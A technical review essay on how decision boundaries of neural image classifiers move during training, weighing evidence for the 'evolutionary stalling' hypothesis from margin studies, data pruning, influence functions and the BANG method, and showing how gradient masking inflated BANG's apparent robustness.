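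Xu and colleagues measured how fast the boundary moved relative to individual images during a single step of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, starting once from an ordinarily trained residual network and once from a partly robust one. They looked at correctly classified images whose predicted label an attacker could change by altering each pixel by less than 8/255 of the brightness range. The boundary moved towards 28.8% of these images in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the step used perturbed versions of the same images to push it away. So in a larger network too, the boundary can move closer to images that are already classified correctly. But one step of adversarial training doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

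*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) tracked individual training images over 200 epochs of ordinary training. Before the network had fitted the whole training set, an image's margin did not predict whether its final margin would be among the smallest. If margins stopped changing once images were classified correctly, early margins should have predicted final ones well. However, these were logit margins, which can change even when the boundary does not move. Testing directly for stalling would require tracking each image's input margin from the moment the network classified it correctly, which none of these studies did.

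### Training long after the last error

The distance may not keep falling. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens after a network has fitted almost all of its training set. They trained three types of convolutional network on each of seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Training lasted 300 epochs for ImageNet and 350 for the others. For each pair of network and dataset, they ran DeepFool on 100 test images and divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image.

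This relative distance generally rose after the networks stopped making training errors. The median increase was 0.0252, and the mean was 0.2452, almost ten times as large, which suggests that the distance grew far more for a few combinations than for the rest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured total relative distances of 0.023 and 0.030 for two CIFAR-10 networks, but these can only be roughly compared with the median increase because Papyan and colleagues rescaled the pixels.

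Papyan and colleagues connected the gain with neural collapse, a pattern in the features that a network passes to its last layer. Late in training, the features of each class's images gather around a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. But *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) reports that neural collapse also occurs in adversarially trained networks, where the arrangement of features withstands attacks much better. Neural collapse alone therefore can't explain how robust a network is.

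The boundary may move closer to the training points while a network is still learning to fit the data, and farther away afterwards. This would be consistent with the Fashion-MNIST network, whose error rates were still not competitive after 40 epochs. It is less consistent with MNIST, where the distance kept falling when the error was already close to zero. The training methods may also have contributed. Papyan and colleagues used batch normalisation and a penalty on large weights, and cut the step size tenfold twice during training. Neither study varied these choices one at a time to measure their effect on the distance.

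*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reports a much larger late improvement, which it calls delayed robustness. The paper measures accuracy under PGD attacks of fixed sizes instead of distance to the boundary. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, this accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and was almost equal to accuracy on unperturbed images after 200,000.

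Humayun and colleagues base their explanation on the regions into which a ReLU network divides the space of inputs. Within each region, the scores change linearly, and crossing from one region to another switches a neuron on or off. They found that, late in training, the borders between regions moved away from the images and gathered near the decision boundary, leaving each image in a larger linear region. But the scores can still change steeply within a large region, so its size alone doesn't determine the image's distance to the decision boundary.

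The PGD results could also be misleading. The attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which contains the same example weight that shrinks as the network becomes confident. This version of PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so it can still use a tiny gradient but not one that is exactly zero. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of a rival class rounds to zero once its score is about 104 below that of the correct class. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, observed this kind of failure in networks trained far past their best test loss. Many input gradients were zero at points away from the boundary, and the fast gradient sign method became much less effective. An attack that fails for this reason makes a network look robust when it isn't, which is called gradient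 masking.

Results from a stronger attack make this explanation less likely. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients, and also found that robustness appeared late in training. This happened in both image classifiers and language models, including the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The language model tests perturbed the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text inside the model, so they provide little evidence about changes to the text itself.

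Fahradyan and colleagues linked the improvement to massive activations, a handful of values inside a network that grow far larger than the rest. To test the connection, they set the largest activations to zero and measured how many predictions stayed the same under attack:

| Network | Unmodified | Largest activations set to zero | Random activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | 39.84% | 21.88% | 38.75% |
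| GPT trained on Shakespeare | 59.38% | 1.95% | 57.30% |
| Pythia 160M | 6.64% | 0.98% | 6.05% |

Removing the largest activations also reduced ordinary accuracy, from 63.48% to 25.98% in the GPT model, so some of the lost stability may result from damage to the network.

Robust accuracy can rise late in training even as the average distance to the boundary falls. If an attack always succeeded whenever success was possible, robust accuracy would be the share of images that are correctly classified and have an input margin larger than the attack size. That share can rise while other images move closer to the boundary. The average distance can also grow while most images remain within the attacker's reach. This might be why the networks of Papyan and colleagues gained distance with batch normalisation, whereas adding it to Humayun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks prevented delayed robustness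 or postponed it considerably.

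## What changes when training examples are moved or removed

Measuring distances during training shows how the boundary moves, but not which training examples move it. The second claim of the stalling hypothesis is that correctly classified examples hardly affect the boundary. Researchers can test this by removing or moving some of these examples, retraining the network, and checking whether the boundary changes.

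A training example with a tiny gradient late in training can still affect the boundary, because it may have shaped the boundary earlier or may be holding it in place now. Suppose three points lie on a line, with class −1 at −1 and class +1 at 1 and 5. The maximum-margin boundary is at 0. If training continues until every logit margin is at least 10, no point has an example weight above 0.00005, so all three contribute tiny gradients. But removing the point at 1 would move the maximum-margin boundary to 2, while removing the point at 5 would leave it at 0.

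An example's influence can also change during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer linear network to predict the features of various animals and plants. It learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. They retrained it without the dog and compared the losses on the other items throughout training. Early on, including the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow, since both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, including the dog made it worse on the sparrow. In another test, they removed examples for only short periods, and the loss changed most when an example was removed at the stage where its estimated influence peaked. This is a toy network, but it shows that an example's gradient at the end of training can be a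 poor guide to its influence over the whole of training.

### Influence by retraining

The most direct definition of influence compares two training runs. The influence of a training example z on an input x is

loss at x after training without z − loss at x after training with z.

A positive value means z helped. The same comparison works for other quantities, such as the input margin of x. This method is called leave-one-out retraining. Covering every CIFAR-10 training image would take 50,000 extra training runs, so researchers often use an approximation called an influence function, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics in 2017.

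The approximation assumes that the trained weights minimise the average loss over N examples. Removing z upsets the balance between the examples' gradients, and the weights shift until the remaining gradients balance again. If g_z and g_x are the gradients of the loss at z and x with respect to the weights, and H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss), then

influence ≈ (1/N) × g_x · H⁻¹g_z.

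The formula gives another reason why an example with a small gradient can be influential. H measures the curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights, which also falls as the network grows confident. In a two-class linear model, an example with weight a contributes to H in proportion to a(1 − a). At a logit margin of 10, both a and a(1 − a) are about 0.000045, so if all the examples have similar margins, the small gradient and the small curvature largely cancel. We can therefore expect an example to have little influence only if its gradient is small compared with those of the other examples.

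Influence functions are much less reliable for deep networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that they matched leave-one-out retraining well for logistic regression but poorly for multilayer networks. Three differences explained most of the mismatch:

- Retraining starts from random weights, whereas the formula starts from the trained ones.
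- To make H invertible, researchers usually add a damping term, which keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer.

The errors from treating the change as linear and from solving the equations approximately were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions instead estimate, roughly, how a trained network would change if we removed an example while keeping the network's predictions close to what they were. This estimate is unsuitable for testing stalling, because the trained weights already contain whatever the example contributed earlier.

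The results of leave-one-out retraining depend heavily on the randomness of training and can miss the effects of groups, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*. For example, removing one of ten nearly identical images from a training set may change almost nothing, even though removing all ten changes a lot. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore removed whole groups of sentences, such as those with a particular grammatical pattern, and retrained language models similar to GPT-2. The sentences that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern.

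### Removing easy examples

Most experiments on image classifiers also remove examples in groups. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues chose the groups by counting forgetting events, in which a network misclassifies an example that it got right the last time the example appeared in a batch. They called an example unforgettable if the network learned it and never got it wrong again. In five training runs, 91.7% of MNIST images were unforgettable every time, compared with 31.3% of CIFAR-10 images. The boundary therefore often moves back across CIFAR-10 images that the network had already classified correctly. Some of these forgetting events may instead come from changes to the images, which the researchers randomly altered each time the network saw them.

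Networks trained from scratch without the least-forgotten images can be nearly as accurate as networks trained on the full set. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed about the same when 30% of the training set was removed this way, and fell by less than 0.2 percentage points at 35%. Removing the same number of images at random reduced accuracy much more. The share that could be removed was 80% on MNIST and 50% on a version of MNIST with the pixels shuffled. Both figures are below the share of unforgettable images, which was 75.3% for the shuffled version, so the network seems to need some unforgettable images.

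In another experiment, Toneva and colleagues alternated between training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that the network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once. Accuracy on the unforgettable images hardly fell during training on only the forgettable ones, but accuracy on the forgettable images fell sharply during training on only the unforgettable ones. Training on forgettable images can thus keep the unforgettable ones on the correct side of the boundary. This is good evidence for a limited version of the second claim, in which easy examples have little effect on the boundary as long as the harder ones remain.

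In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) identified many of these easy examples after only a few epochs, using two scores, each averaged over ten training runs. GraNd is the norm of an example's gradient, and EL2N is the norm of the last-layer gradient, which Katharopoulos and Fleuret also used. They proved that removing an example from one training step changes how fast any other example's loss falls by at most a constant times the removed example's gradient norm. But this bound covers only one step, and small effects can add up over thousands of steps.

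Using EL2N, Paul and colleagues removed half of CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy, and a quarter of CIFAR-100 with a drop of at most 1%. They also reported that GraNd worked before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, could not reproduce the GraNd result, and Paul and colleagues withdrew it after he traced it to a software bug.

Removing many more easy examples eventually makes the network much worse. Paul and colleagues suspect that the hardest examples alone leave out whole kinds of images that appear in the test set. When they trained on only 40% of CIFAR-10, they got the best results by also leaving out the 500 or so images with the highest scores. When some labels were incorrect, it helped to leave out more. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) reports a worse failure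 on a dataset containing deliberately corrupted images. With half the data removed, a network trained on a random subset reached 65.42% accuracy, while one trained on the images with the highest EL2N scores reached 37.57%. With 70% removed, the figures were 56.72% and 10.75%. Corrupted images are hard to classify, so a method that keeps hard images probably keeps many of them.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) explains when it is better to keep easy examples than hard ones. In its theory, one linear classifier labels random inputs, and another learns from a subset chosen by distance to the first one's boundary. If the original dataset is large relative to the number of input dimensions, it is best to keep the examples nearest the boundary, because they locate it most precisely. If the dataset is small, it is better to keep the examples farthest away, which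 give the boundary's rough direction. Keeping the nearest ones in that case can be worse than choosing at random.

Sorscher and colleagues saw the same switch when they trained a residual network on subsets of CIFAR-10. They think earlier researchers missed it because they started with large datasets. Pruning also gets harder on larger image datasets. Researchers had previously removed 20% of ImageNet without losing accuracy, but most of the ten scoring methods that Sorscher and colleagues compared on ImageNet performed poorly.

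### Robustness after pruning

These studies judged pruned training sets by accuracy on ordinary test images, which can stay the same even if the boundary moves much closer to those images. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) points out that pruning changes the distribution of margins in the training set, and that methods for keeping hard examples favour those with small margins. To find out how pruning affects robustness, researchers have to attack the retrained networks.

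Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, did this with subsets of easy images. They measured how steeply each image's loss changed as its pixels changed, averaged this over training, and kept the images with the lowest values. They compared these with random subsets of the same size, using ordinary training and TRADES, a form of adversarial training. These are their results for subsets containing 60% of the training images:

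| Training | Dataset | Subset | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | Random | 93.30% | 49.51% |
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | Easiest | 89.57% | 56.11% |
| Ordinary | CIFAR-100 | Random | 73.76% | 24.45% |
| Ordinary | CIFAR-100 | Easiest | 72.01% | 31.88% |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | Random | 78.07% | 46.27% |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | Easiest | 79.45% | 48.01% |
| TRADES | CIFAR-100 | Random | 47.54% | 22.40% |
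| TRADES | CIFAR-100 | Easiest | 50.25% | 25.53% |

The robust accuracies for the two training methods aren't comparable, because the attack on the TRADES networks could change each pixel ten times as much. The limit for the ordinarily trained networks was 0.8/255 of the brightness range, less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. Both attacks were versions of PGD, so a stronger attack might reduce or remove the advantage of the easy subsets. That advantage also depended on subset size. With ordinary training on 20% of CIFAR-10, the random subset gave higher robust accuracy (54.53%) than the easy subset (51.71%).

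Ramesh and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smoother boundary. In a simple example with 1,200 points in a plane, a network trained on all the points had a boundary that curved around the hard ones, while one trained on the easiest 720 had a smoother boundary. On CIFAR-10, they found that training on the easy subset made the easy images more robust than training on a random subset did. Rozsa and colleagues' argument partly predicts this, since the harder examples seem to pull the boundary towards the easier ones. But removing the easiest images and measuring whether the boundary moved closer to those images would be a stronger test of the second claim. Ramesh and colleagues compared their easy subsets with random subsets and ones chosen by several other methods, but not with subsets of the hardest images.

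Their random subsets also show that ordinary and robust accuracy can move in opposite directions. With ordinary training on CIFAR-100, increasing the subset from 20% to 60% of the images raised ordinary accuracy from 55.06% to 73.76% but reduced robust accuracy from 29.33% to 24.45%. The share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack fell from about 53% to 33%. The additional training images may have brought the boundary closer, as in Vardi and colleagues' theory, but the networks trained on more images may also have trained for more steps. Under TRADES, robust accuracy rose with the number of images.

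### Moving examples slightly

Moving a training example, unlike removing one, doesn't change the size of the training set. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) moved training examples and measured how the boundary responded. They measured the input margin separately for each set of directions, using a version of DeepFool that could move an input only in those directions.

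They first trained a deep network on 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, where only one direction carried information about the class. The boundary was much closer to the points along that direction. The median distance was 2.5, compared with 12.4 when DeepFool could move points in any combination of the other directions.

They then created data that a network could separate in two ways. In one direction, the points formed twelve bands of alternating class, 10 units apart. In another direction, the points of class +1 were at ε and those of class −1 at −ε. A network could make eleven cuts between the bands, leaving every point as much as 5 units from the boundary, or a single flat cut between ε and −ε, leaving the points only about ε away.

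When ε was below 0.2, the networks cut between the bands. Above 0.5, they abruptly switched to the single flat cut. Increasing ε from 0.2 to 0.5 moves each training point by only 0.3 units, but it can bring the boundary about ten times closer to the data. Both cuts classified all the test points correctly, and changing the random seed made no difference. Training produced the nearer boundary even though one much farther away would have separated the classes just as well.

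Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also changed the boundary of a network that had finished training, by training it for a few more epochs on CIFAR-10 training images blurred to remove fine detail. Its boundary moved far away in the directions corresponding to fine detail, while its accuracy on ordinary test images was still 90.79%. A network trained only on the original images classified just 27.45% of blurred test images correctly, so probably many of the blurred training images had large gradients at first. The experiment shows that the boundary can move again when training resumes on altered data, but it does not show that the original, correctly classified images were moving it.

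In this network, the boundary moved away from the training images in directions along which they no longer varied. Melamed and colleagues' theorem predicts that the boundary stays close in such directions, but it covers only two-layer networks, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a deep convolutional network. The results therefore don't contradict each other, but they show that the theorem can't simply be extended to image classifiers.

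Moving a few training images can shift the decision boundary near them without changing test accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a residual network with 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and randomly chose 100 of the 50,000 training images. They used DeepFool to move each one just across the boundary, kept its original label, and continued training. Test accuracy was still 90%, but the boundary around those 100 images had moved much farther away in the direction of the original perturbation. It changed much less around 1,000 images that they hadn't moved.

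The example weights suggest why this works. A confidently classified image has almost no influence on training, but moving it a short distance to the boundary greatly increases its weight. Training then pushes the nearby part of the boundary away until the image is safely on the correct side again. This supports the idea that low weights keep training from moving the boundary farther away, at least near these images.

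### Redundant, nearby and rare examples

An example's distance from the boundary doesn't by itself determine whether removing it will move the boundary. If the line in the first example had two points of class +1 at 1, both would be the closest of their class to the boundary, but removing either one would leave the maximum-margin boundary at 0 because the other would still be at 1. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also note that, in a deep network, the examples that support the boundary need not be the ones nearest to it.

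Rare examples are the clearest exception to the claim that correctly classified examples have little influence. In 2020, Feldman and Zhang defined an example's memorisation score as

probability of a correct answer after training with the example − probability after training without it.

A score near 1 means that the network usually classifies the example correctly only if it trains on that example, so including the example moves the boundary to the other side of it. Once the network has fitted the example, the example's gradient can become very small, but removing the example and retraining would still change the network's prediction for it.

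According to Paul and colleagues, Feldman and Zhang found that image classifiers are less accurate when trained without the images that have high memorisation scores. A possible reason, from Feldman's earlier theory, is that memorising the only training example of a rare kind of input can help the network classify similar inputs later. Memorising a mislabelled image has no such benefit. On CIFAR-100, Paul and colleagues found that memorisation scores did not correlate with GraNd, EL2N or the number of forgetting events, so methods that rank examples by gradient size or forgetting can overlook the memorised examples that most help accuracy.

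Rare training examples may make a network more accurate but less robust. The images that Ramesh and colleagues ranked as hardest tended to be unusual members of their class. With ordinary training on 60% of CIFAR-10, using the easiest images instead of a random subset raised robust accuracy by 6.6 percentage points but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.7. Some unusual images may therefore help a network classify new inputs but also bring its decision boundary closer to typical images.

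## A training method that amplifies correctly classified examples

If small gradients stop correctly classified examples from moving the decision boundary, then enlarging those gradients during training should push the boundary away from them. Rozsa and colleagues based a training method called Batch Adjusted Network Gradients (BANG) on this idea, and its results are their main experimental support for evolutionary stalling. The largest of these seemingly dramatic improvements was measured with an attack that usually had no gradient to follow.

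### How BANG scales gradients

For every example in a batch, BANG takes the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the output of a layer and computes its Euclidean norm. Dividing by the largest such norm in the batch gives a relative norm r between 0 and 1. BANG then multiplies the example's contribution to that layer's weight update by

(1/r)^(ε(1 − r)).

The parameter ε sets how strongly BANG evens out the gradients, and ε = 0 gives ordinary training. The factor 1 − r in the exponent concentrates the boost on examples with small gradients. With ε = 0.8, the scaling works out as follows:

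| Relative norm | Exponent | Scaling factor | Relative norm after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 0.792 | 38 | 0.38 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79992 | 1,584 | 0.16 |

A gradient that was 10,000 times smaller than the largest in the batch is now only about six times smaller. The order of the examples by gradient size stays the same as long as ε is below about 0.88, which covers every setting that Rozsa and colleagues report.

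After averaging the scaled contributions, BANG multiplies the result by a second parameter, β. Each layer could have its own ε and β, but Rozsa and colleagues used the same values throughout the network, so β only changed the learning rate.

Correct examples benefit from the formula because they usually have small gradients; whether the network's answer is right isn't an input. How much an image benefits also depends on the rest of its batch. BANG calculates the factors separately for each layer and backpropagates the unscaled gradients. The same image might therefore get a factor of 5 in one layer and 20 in another, so ordinary training with fixed example weights generally wouldn't produce the same complete update.

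BANG can greatly shift the balance between correctly and incorrectly classified images in a batch. In the earlier two-class example, 10 misclassified images with a logit margin of −2 had a total weight of 8.8, and 990 correctly classified ones with a margin of 5 had a total of 6.6. In the last layer, where the gradient norm is proportional to the example weight, BANG with ε = 0.8 raises the weight of each correctly classified image from 0.0067 to about 0.32. This brings their total to 319, which is 36 times that of the misclassified images.

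Normalised gradient descent, which speeds up convergence in linear models, lengthens the whole step without changing each example's share of it. BANG changes those shares and can also lengthen the step, but no scaled gradient exceeds the largest original gradient in the batch, so the updates still shrink once every example in the batch is classified correctly with high confidence.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

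Rozsa and colleagues tested BANG on two small convolutional networks, one with four layers for MNIST and one with five for CIFAR-10. In preliminary runs, BANG tended to make the MNIST network overfit and give very confident answers, even on test images it misclassified. They therefore gave both networks a dropout layer, which randomly switches off units during training. This reduced the problem and improved accuracy under ordinary training.

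Rozsa and colleagues tried 13 values of β and 13 of ε on each dataset, training one network per combination. They used ε between 0.78 and 0.84 for MNIST and between 0.80 and 0.86 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network makes many more mistakes, and they found that it became more robust if they halved ε for misclassified images. With this change and ε = 0.8, a relative norm of 0.5 rises to 0.66 for a correctly classified image but only to 0.57 for a misclassified one.

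They attacked every correctly classified test image in two ways. The first was the fast gradient sign method, which moves an image in a single direction. They set no limit on the distance moved, except that pixel values had to stay between 0 and 255.

The second attack, known as hot/cold, comes from Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*. It starts from the network's scores, before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

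1. Choose a target class. For BANG, this was always the runner-up.
2. Make a list with one number per class. Enter the absolute value of the target's score for the target class, minus the current class's score for the current class, and zero for all the others.
3. Backpropagate this list to the pixels, which gives a direction that raises the target's score and lowers the current one.
4. Search along this direction for the smallest change that alters the network's answer.

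For each dataset, the results below cover two ordinarily trained networks and six trained with BANG. PASS measures the structural similarity between the original and perturbed images after aligning them, with 1 meaning identical.

| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, BANG | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, BANG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 99.15–99.16% | 99.11–99.32% | 79.55–79.59% | 79.22–80.43% |
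| Fast gradient sign success | 90.3–91.4% | 1.5–4.5% | 96.5–96.7% | 34.3–45.9% |
| Hot/cold success | 99.5–99.8% | 94.2–99.0% | 98.9–99.0% | 95.9–98.3% |
| Hot/cold: largest pixel change, average | 122–123 | 147–204 | 18–22 | 48–77 |
| Hot/cold: PASS, average | 0.75 | 0.47–0.64 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.80–0.90 |

BANG made little difference to accuracy in these networks, although other parameter settings reduced it. The fast gradient sign attack's success rate on MNIST fell from over 90% to under 2% in the best cases, but the hot/cold attack still succeeded on at least 94% of images. The hot/cold attack did need larger and more visible changes, on average, against all twelve BANG networks.

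Rozsa and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise to 1,000 test images per dataset, 1,000 times at each noise level. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 100 changed the ordinary network's prediction about 20% of the time and the BANG network's prediction 3% of the time. On CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 40, the figures were 46.0% and 39.1%. Noise this strong is plainly visible, and random noise mostly doesn't point in the directions an attacker would choose.

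### All-zero gradients

Rozsa and colleagues explained why the fast gradient sign method did so badly. Almost every failure on MNIST, and most failures on CIFAR-10, occurred because the gradient of the loss was zero at every pixel. The attack then has no direction to move in, so it leaves the image unchanged no matter how close the boundary is.

This is gradient masking, probably caused by the example weight. The gradient that the attack follows contains this weight, so the gradient shrinks as the network grows more confident.

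A computer's limited precision turns a tiny gradient into an exact zero. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* writes the gradient for several classes as

(p_y − 1) × (gradient of the correct score) + sum over rivals k of p_k × (gradient of rival score k).

In standard 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the correct class leads by about 17, and the first term disappears. The gradient then still shows how to raise the rivals' scores, but not how to lower the correct one. At the lead of about 104 mentioned earlier, the rivals' probabilities also round to zero, so the whole gradient is zero.

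BANG encourages such large scores because it keeps increasing the margins of confident examples. If the largest gradient norm in a batch is close to 1 and ε is 0.8, an example with a margin of 50 has about as much weight as one with a margin of 10 has in ordinary training. This fits the overconfidence Rozsa and colleagues saw in preliminary runs. They didn't report the networks' scores, so the final networks' margins are unknown.

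The hot/cold results also suggest that the zeros come from the softmax. The attack backpropagates through the same layers as the fast gradient sign method, although Rozsa and colleagues call it "non-gradient-based". It starts from the scores, however, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect it. It found a working direction for at least 94% of the images, so the layers below the softmax could still pass back a useful signal.

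### Earlier defences that failed in the same way

Researchers had already seen this problem in defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first. The method divides the scores by a large constant, called the temperature, during training and removes the division afterwards. The network compensates by learning much larger scores. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that training at a temperature of 100 on MNIST raised the average total size of the ten scores from 5.8 to 482.

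An existing attack that changed a few pixels at a time succeeded on 0.45% of images against the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner changed it to follow the gradient of the network's final output, but large scores made that gradient vanish. When they divided the scores by 100 before calculating the gradient and slightly changed how the attack chose pixels, it succeeded on 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Rozsa and colleagues cite this work as a reason to prefer BANG to distillation, but they didn't try dividing the scores when they attacked their own networks.

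A closer parallel is *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017), which proposed training networks with saturated units, meaning that small changes to a unit's input barely change its output. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained their own versions on MNIST. The saturated sigmoid network, whose units output values between 0 and 1, kept 96.6% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method. But for 97.9% of the images, every entry of the gradient was zero, so the attack left those images unchanged. With a more stable estimate of the gradient, accuracy fell to 1.7%.

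Brendel and Bethge's ReLU network resembles the BANG networks more closely. Its softmax had saturated, and scaling down the scores while calculating the gradient reduced accuracy under attack from 98.0% to 8.4%. They used the scaled-down network only to find the perturbation, then tested it on the original network. They didn't have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they could not be sure that the same attack would work on Nayebi and Ganguli's networks.

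Later attacks build the correction in. One of the attacks in AutoAttack targets one wrong class at a time and replaces the cross-entropy loss with

−(correct score − target class's score) / (highest score − average of the third- and fourth-highest scores).

Multiplying all the scores by ten changes neither this ratio nor its gradient. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps cross-entropy but first rescales the scores so that the gap between the top two equals a chosen number t. With two classes, the gradient's size is then proportional to t/(1 + e^t), which is largest at t ≈ 1.28. An image with a margin of 1,000 gives the attacker as large a gradient as an image with a small margin, if the ratio of the margin's slope to the margin is the same for both.

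Changing how much each example counts can also cause masking that is harder to notice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) reports this for a method that reweights examples during adversarial training, where the masking became apparent only when the attacker rescaled the logits.

### BANG and the warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradients that were unusable or misleading. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. BANG was not among the nine because Rozsa and colleagues published it at a computer vision conference that year.

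Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients do better than attacks with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- Allowing larger perturbations doesn't increase the success rate.

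The BANG experiments are relevant to two of these. The fast gradient sign method could change pixels across their whole range but failed on up to 98% of MNIST images. This is weak evidence by itself, because the attack searches only one direction and also failed on about 9% of images in the ordinary networks. For one MNIST network, random noise changed the answer 3% of the time, while the fast gradient sign method succeeded on only 1.68% of images. For one CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 39.1% and 34.27%. These comparisons are rough because the two tests used different sets of images and the noise was very strong.

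Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence could mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. For BANG, the direct observation of all-zero gradients matters more than the checklist, because it means that the fall in fast gradient sign success from over 90% to under 2% can't count as evidence that the boundary moved.

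### Evidence from the other tests

With BANG training, the average largest pixel change in the hot/cold perturbations rose from about 122 to as much as 204 on MNIST, and from about 20 to between 48 and 77 on CIFAR-10. Masking at the softmax can't explain this increase, because multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the attack's direction, and the search along that direction uses only the network's predicted classes. The increase is some evidence that BANG moved the boundary farther from the test images, at least in the directions the attack searched.

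However, the hot/cold attack gives only a loose upper bound on the distance to the boundary. On the ordinary MNIST networks, it changed the most-altered pixel by about 122 on average, but the fast gradient sign method needed a change of only about 41 where it succeeded. Measured by the largest pixel change, the boundary was therefore often much closer than the hot/cold attack indicated. The same could be true of the BANG networks, where zero gradients disabled the fast gradient sign method.

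The hot/cold direction also depends on the scores' absolute values, although only the differences between scores affect the predicted class. If the current class has a score of 50 and the runner-up a score of 5, the attack puts ten times as much emphasis on lowering the first as on raising the second. Adding 100 to every score would reduce that ratio to about 1.4 without moving the boundary. BANG could therefore have made the attack less efficient by changing the scores, which might explain some of the increase in perturbation size.

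Where the fast gradient sign method did have a gradient, it found adversarial examples very close to the original images. Against one CIFAR-10 network trained with BANG, it succeeded on 46% of images, with an average change of 2 out of 255 per pixel. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on nearly all images, with an average change of 4. These results show that many images still had a boundary within an imperceptible distance. They don't show that BANG brought the boundary closer, because the 46% probably include most of the images about which the network was least confident.

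An iterative attack that recalculates its direction after each step would have been a better test, because a defence that withstands a single-step attack can fail against an iterative one. Rozsa and Boult (2019), who also worked on BANG, tested networks whose units respond only to inputs within a limited range in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*. One such MNIST network kept 68.13% accuracy under the single-step fast gradient sign method but only 2.39% under PGD, an iterative attack, with the same limit on pixel changes. They tested this defence with six attacks and compared it on MNIST with ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but not with BANG.

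The noise tests don't use gradients either, so the improvement on MNIST is probably real. Rozsa and colleagues chose images that both networks classified correctly at every checkpoint, starting early in training. If correct examples stall, the region around such images should change little. Yet noise fooled the ordinary MNIST network very often at first and steadily less often as training went on. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network did not improve, which fits the hypothesis better. But these were all test images, and the evolutionary stalling hypothesis is about training images. None of the experiments measured how far the boundary was from the images that BANG had amplified.

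Even if BANG did move the boundary, the experiments don't show that the extra influence of correct examples caused the move. BANG can multiply a small gradient by a thousand or more, so it also makes the weight updates larger. In linear models and some deep networks, larger updates alone can increase the input margin, as the earlier results on training after perfect accuracy showed. A fair comparison would train an ordinary network with updates of the same overall size but leave each example's share of the update unchanged.

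Another result fits poorly with the simplest version of the hypothesis. When Rozsa and colleagues used BANG to fine-tune ordinarily trained networks, the networks were far less robust than those trained with BANG from the start. If correct examples were close to the boundary only because they had stopped influencing training, restoring their influence should have moved the boundary away. The failure suggests that BANG's effect depends on what the network learns early in training, as gradient starvation would predict, but Rozsa and colleagues give no figures or details of the fine-tuning.

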